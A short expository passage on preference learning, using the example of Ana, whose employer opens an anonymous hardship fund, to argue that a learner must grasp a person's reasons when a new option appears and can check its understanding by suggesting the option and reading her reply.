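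When a new option appears, the learner most needs to know the person's reasons. Suppose Ana's employer sets up a hardship fund that staff can give to anonymously. Her past choices include no anonymous gifts, and her rule mentions only loans. A learner that generalises from her loans might suggest that she keep lending in person, while one that reads her rule broadly might keep her away from the fund. If she refuses loans because she doesn't want her staff to feel indebted to her, the fund would let her help them without that drawback. The learner could suggest the fund and find out from her answer whether it had understood the rule.
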